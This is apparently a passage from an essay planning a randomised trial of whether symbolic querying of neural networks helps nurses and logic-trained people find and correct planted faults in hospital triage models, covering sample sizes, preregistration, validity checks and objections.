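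Comparing free querying with several groups creates the same problem, but the researchers can avoid a further correction by testing in a fixed order. For each outcome, they compare free querying first with the no-explanation group, then with the placebo group, then with the plain-sentence group, and stop at the first comparison that isn't significant. Any remaining comparisons are exploratory.

The same guidelines call for a 0.5% significance level for new claims about the effects of AI and suggest planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. That would take 167 to 296 people per group. The money might be better spent on two trials by different teams, with 84 people per group, because the second team would also test whether the result depends on the first team's networks and instructions.

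#### Repeated items

If 63 people each predict 48 decisions, the researchers have 3,024 answers, but those answers are not independent. Someone who misunderstands a rule will get many answers wrong for the same reason, so treating the answers as independent would make the results look far more certain than they are. The notes are a sample too, and a few unusually hard ones can affect a whole group's results. A mixed model handles both problems by giving each person and each item its own adjustment. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret explanations, used such a model and planned for about 53 people in each of six conditions. The hospital trial should also include an adjustment for each network, since the same networks recur across participants.

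Giving each participant more items reduces the number of participants needed, but only up to a point. Siu and colleagues' participants each judged 30 specifications, and part of the 20-point spread in their scores was luck in individual answers. Without that luck, the spread would be about 18 points, which reflects real differences between people. Detecting a 10-point difference between groups would take about 85 people per group with 10 items each, and about 52 even with unlimited items.

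Each person judges only six networks, which limits the study's power to detect a benefit in fault finding. With 84 people per group, a true 10-point benefit would produce a significant result only about half the time, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence against the second claim. Reaching 80% power would take about 145 people per group.

Adjusting for baseline scores can reduce the number of participants needed. If people's scores on the practice network correlate at 0.5 with their later scores, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance, so 47 people give about the same precision as 63 would without it.

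#### The total

With five groups of 84 from each occupation, the trial would need 420 nurses and 420 people trained in logic. This is larger than most studies but not out of proportion, since *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* found an average of about 350 participants in studies that compared separate groups of non-experts. The trial could show whether querying helps each occupation. Showing that it helps one more than the other would take about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups.

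All of these figures depend on a standard deviation from a different task. A pilot with 20 or 30 people should check that value and also show whether the tasks are too easy or too hard for any explanation to make a difference.

### Checks before anyone takes part

Stumpf and colleagues want researchers to establish that an explanation is technically sound before they test it on users. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* gives the reason: with unfaithful explanations, a study may measure nothing but a placebo effect. The hospital trial should go ahead only if it passes these checks:

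- *Probe controls.* The software uses probes for properties such as ward and age group. Each must work on new notes, and do much better than the same kind of probe trained on random labels.
- *Relevant cases only.* For every rule, the software reports how many notes meet the condition and calculates the truth value on those notes alone. It gives a warning instead of a perfect score when no notes meet the condition.
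- *Subgroup fidelity.* The ten facts must describe the network's decisions accurately for each ward, sex and age group, as well as overall.
- *Random seeds.* The researchers repeat the training of networks and probes with different seeds, and drop any fact that appears or disappears with the seed.
- *Faults.* The planted faults must show up in the faulty networks and be absent from the sound ones. Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar check on all 56 of their models.

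The shortcut networks can't pass every check because their fever symbol is wrong by design. For these networks, the researchers confirm that the symbol has the planted error and no others.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their hypotheses, outcomes, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis. This preregistration lets readers check whether the reported outcome is the one the researchers originally chose. Both experiments in *The As-If Machine* were preregistered, with a target of 300 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations with 80% power. The paper lists where the researchers departed from their plans.

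Few studies of people and AI meet this standard, according to *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025). Collins has read hundreds of the field's experimental papers, looking for ideas to apply in finance. He reports that almost none were preregistered, that the experiments were underpowered, and that fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. This is one reader's experience and not a systematic count. He also gives a convincing reason for the lack of replications, which is that many experiments use specially built models and software that another team would need copies of. The hospital team should therefore release its eighteen networks, the notes and the query software along with the data.

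Participants will know whether they have a query tool, but they needn't know what the other groups have. The people who retrain the networks and analyse the results shouldn't know who was in which group until the analysis is complete.

### What different results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Higher ratings or confidence, but no better prediction | People like the tool or feel that they understand, as with the pension placebos |
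| Querying and placebo equally good, and both better than nothing | Asking questions makes people study the examples more closely |
| More faults found, but also more sound networks rejected | People have become more suspicious, not better at telling networks apart |
| Better prediction, but no better corrections | People understand the network but can't state the right change, or retraining doesn't carry it out |
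| Better corrections, but no better prediction | The tool helps people find a useful change without understanding the network more generally |
| Benefits for ward and subgroup faults, but more approvals of the shortcut networks | People trust the name of the fever symbol, and the explanation makes this fault harder to see |
| Fixed rules as good as free querying | A well-chosen list is enough, and users don't need to learn to write queries |
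| Plain sentences as good as formulas | The information helps, and logic adds nothing for readers |
| Benefits for people trained in logic only | Nurses need training or a different notation |
| Querying better than plain sentences on all three outcomes, for nurses | The claim holds for this task and these faults |

To show that one explanation is as good as another, a study needs more than the lack of a significant difference, which could just mean that the trial was too small. The researchers have to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference is smaller than that. Eighty-four people per group would be enough for a margin of 10 points, but a margin of 5 would need about 274 per group.

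If prediction improves but corrections don't, the rules that people wrote should show why. Suppose a network marks patients as urgent because they are on a particular ward. If a nurse writes the right correction, that the ward must never affect urgency, and the retrained network still makes the same mistake, the fault lies in the retraining. If she instead writes that no patient on that ward is urgent, the fault lies in how she turned her intention into a rule.

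### Objections

The most obvious objection is the cost. At an assumed $40 an hour, 840 people for three hours would cost about $100,000, excluding software and the researchers' time. That is a lot for a small research group. A hospital could lose far more by relying on a correction that doesn't work, but the hospital isn't paying for the research. Open-source platforms such as *WebXAII* (2025) make experiments on explanations cheaper to build, and other teams could reuse the networks.

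In many fields, the supply of experts limits a study more than money does. Engineers who check formal specifications, for example, are much harder to find than nurses. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) surveyed 41 people at Bosch, a large engineering company, including 20 systems or safety engineers. Even if all 41 joined a two-group trial, it would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. When participants are this scarce, it's better to have each of them try both explanations being compared.

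The objection that the task is artificial is harder to answer. Invented notes are tidier than real ones, half of the networks are faulty, and participants know to look for faults, while a nurse on a busy ward has no such warning. But researchers can score fault finding only if they know what the faults are, which they rarely do for a system in real use, so the first study should use planted faults. A positive result would justify a second study in a hospital, using faults that are discovered later, but a negative result under such favourable conditions would be a good reason not to run one.

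Methods may also change before a study is finished. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) let participants use a new model, Claude Opus 4, that came out during data collection. Only 11% did, and it made no significant difference to the results. The hospital trial can avoid the problem by using the same versions throughout, though its results may then describe an outdated system. This objection is weaker for symbolic querying than for language models. The quagga demonstration in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* dates from 2021, which has left plenty of time for a study.

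A more basic objection is that such trials address the wrong question. After trying out a protocol with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for studies of how AI changes people's abilities. It recommended detailed descriptions of what people do with the system, because regulators and designers don't usually need a yes-or-no answer. This is good advice for someone designing a query tool, who will learn more from watching ten nurses than from an average. But testing whether querying *improves* alignment requires a comparison, because watching people use a tool can't show how they would have done without it.

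### Cheaper studies

AIhub calls for more efficient ways to evaluate explanations before testing them with real users. Several small studies would help decide whether the full trial is worth running.

The easiest check needs no participants. The researchers know the planted faults, so they can write the right corrections themselves, retrain the networks and test them on new notes. If the ward still affects the predicted urgency after a perfect correction, no explanation could help users fix the fault with this method, and the researchers should improve the retraining before they recruit anyone.

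Another study could test how people interpret truth values. Researchers could show 63 people the truth value of 0.96 from the invented zebra example, show another 63 the value of 0.19 for the relevant pictures alone, and ask both groups to predict the network's output for ten striped horses. This would take a few minutes online and show whether the usual way of calculating truth values misleads readers.

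When experts are scarce, each can use two explanations on different networks, in random order. If participants' two scores correlate at 0.5, about 32 people are enough to detect a 10-point difference, compared with 126 split between two groups. However, what people learn from the first explanation can affect how they use the second. Someone who has just found a ward fault by querying will probably look for one in the next network too.

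Very small randomised studies can also detect large effects. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether AI agents help researchers reproduce published results, with five participants and 20 papers. It found a significant benefit, but was too small to show whether the benefit varied between fields. All five participants were also co-authors, who might have wanted the study to succeed. A similar study of querying should recruit people with no stake in the result.
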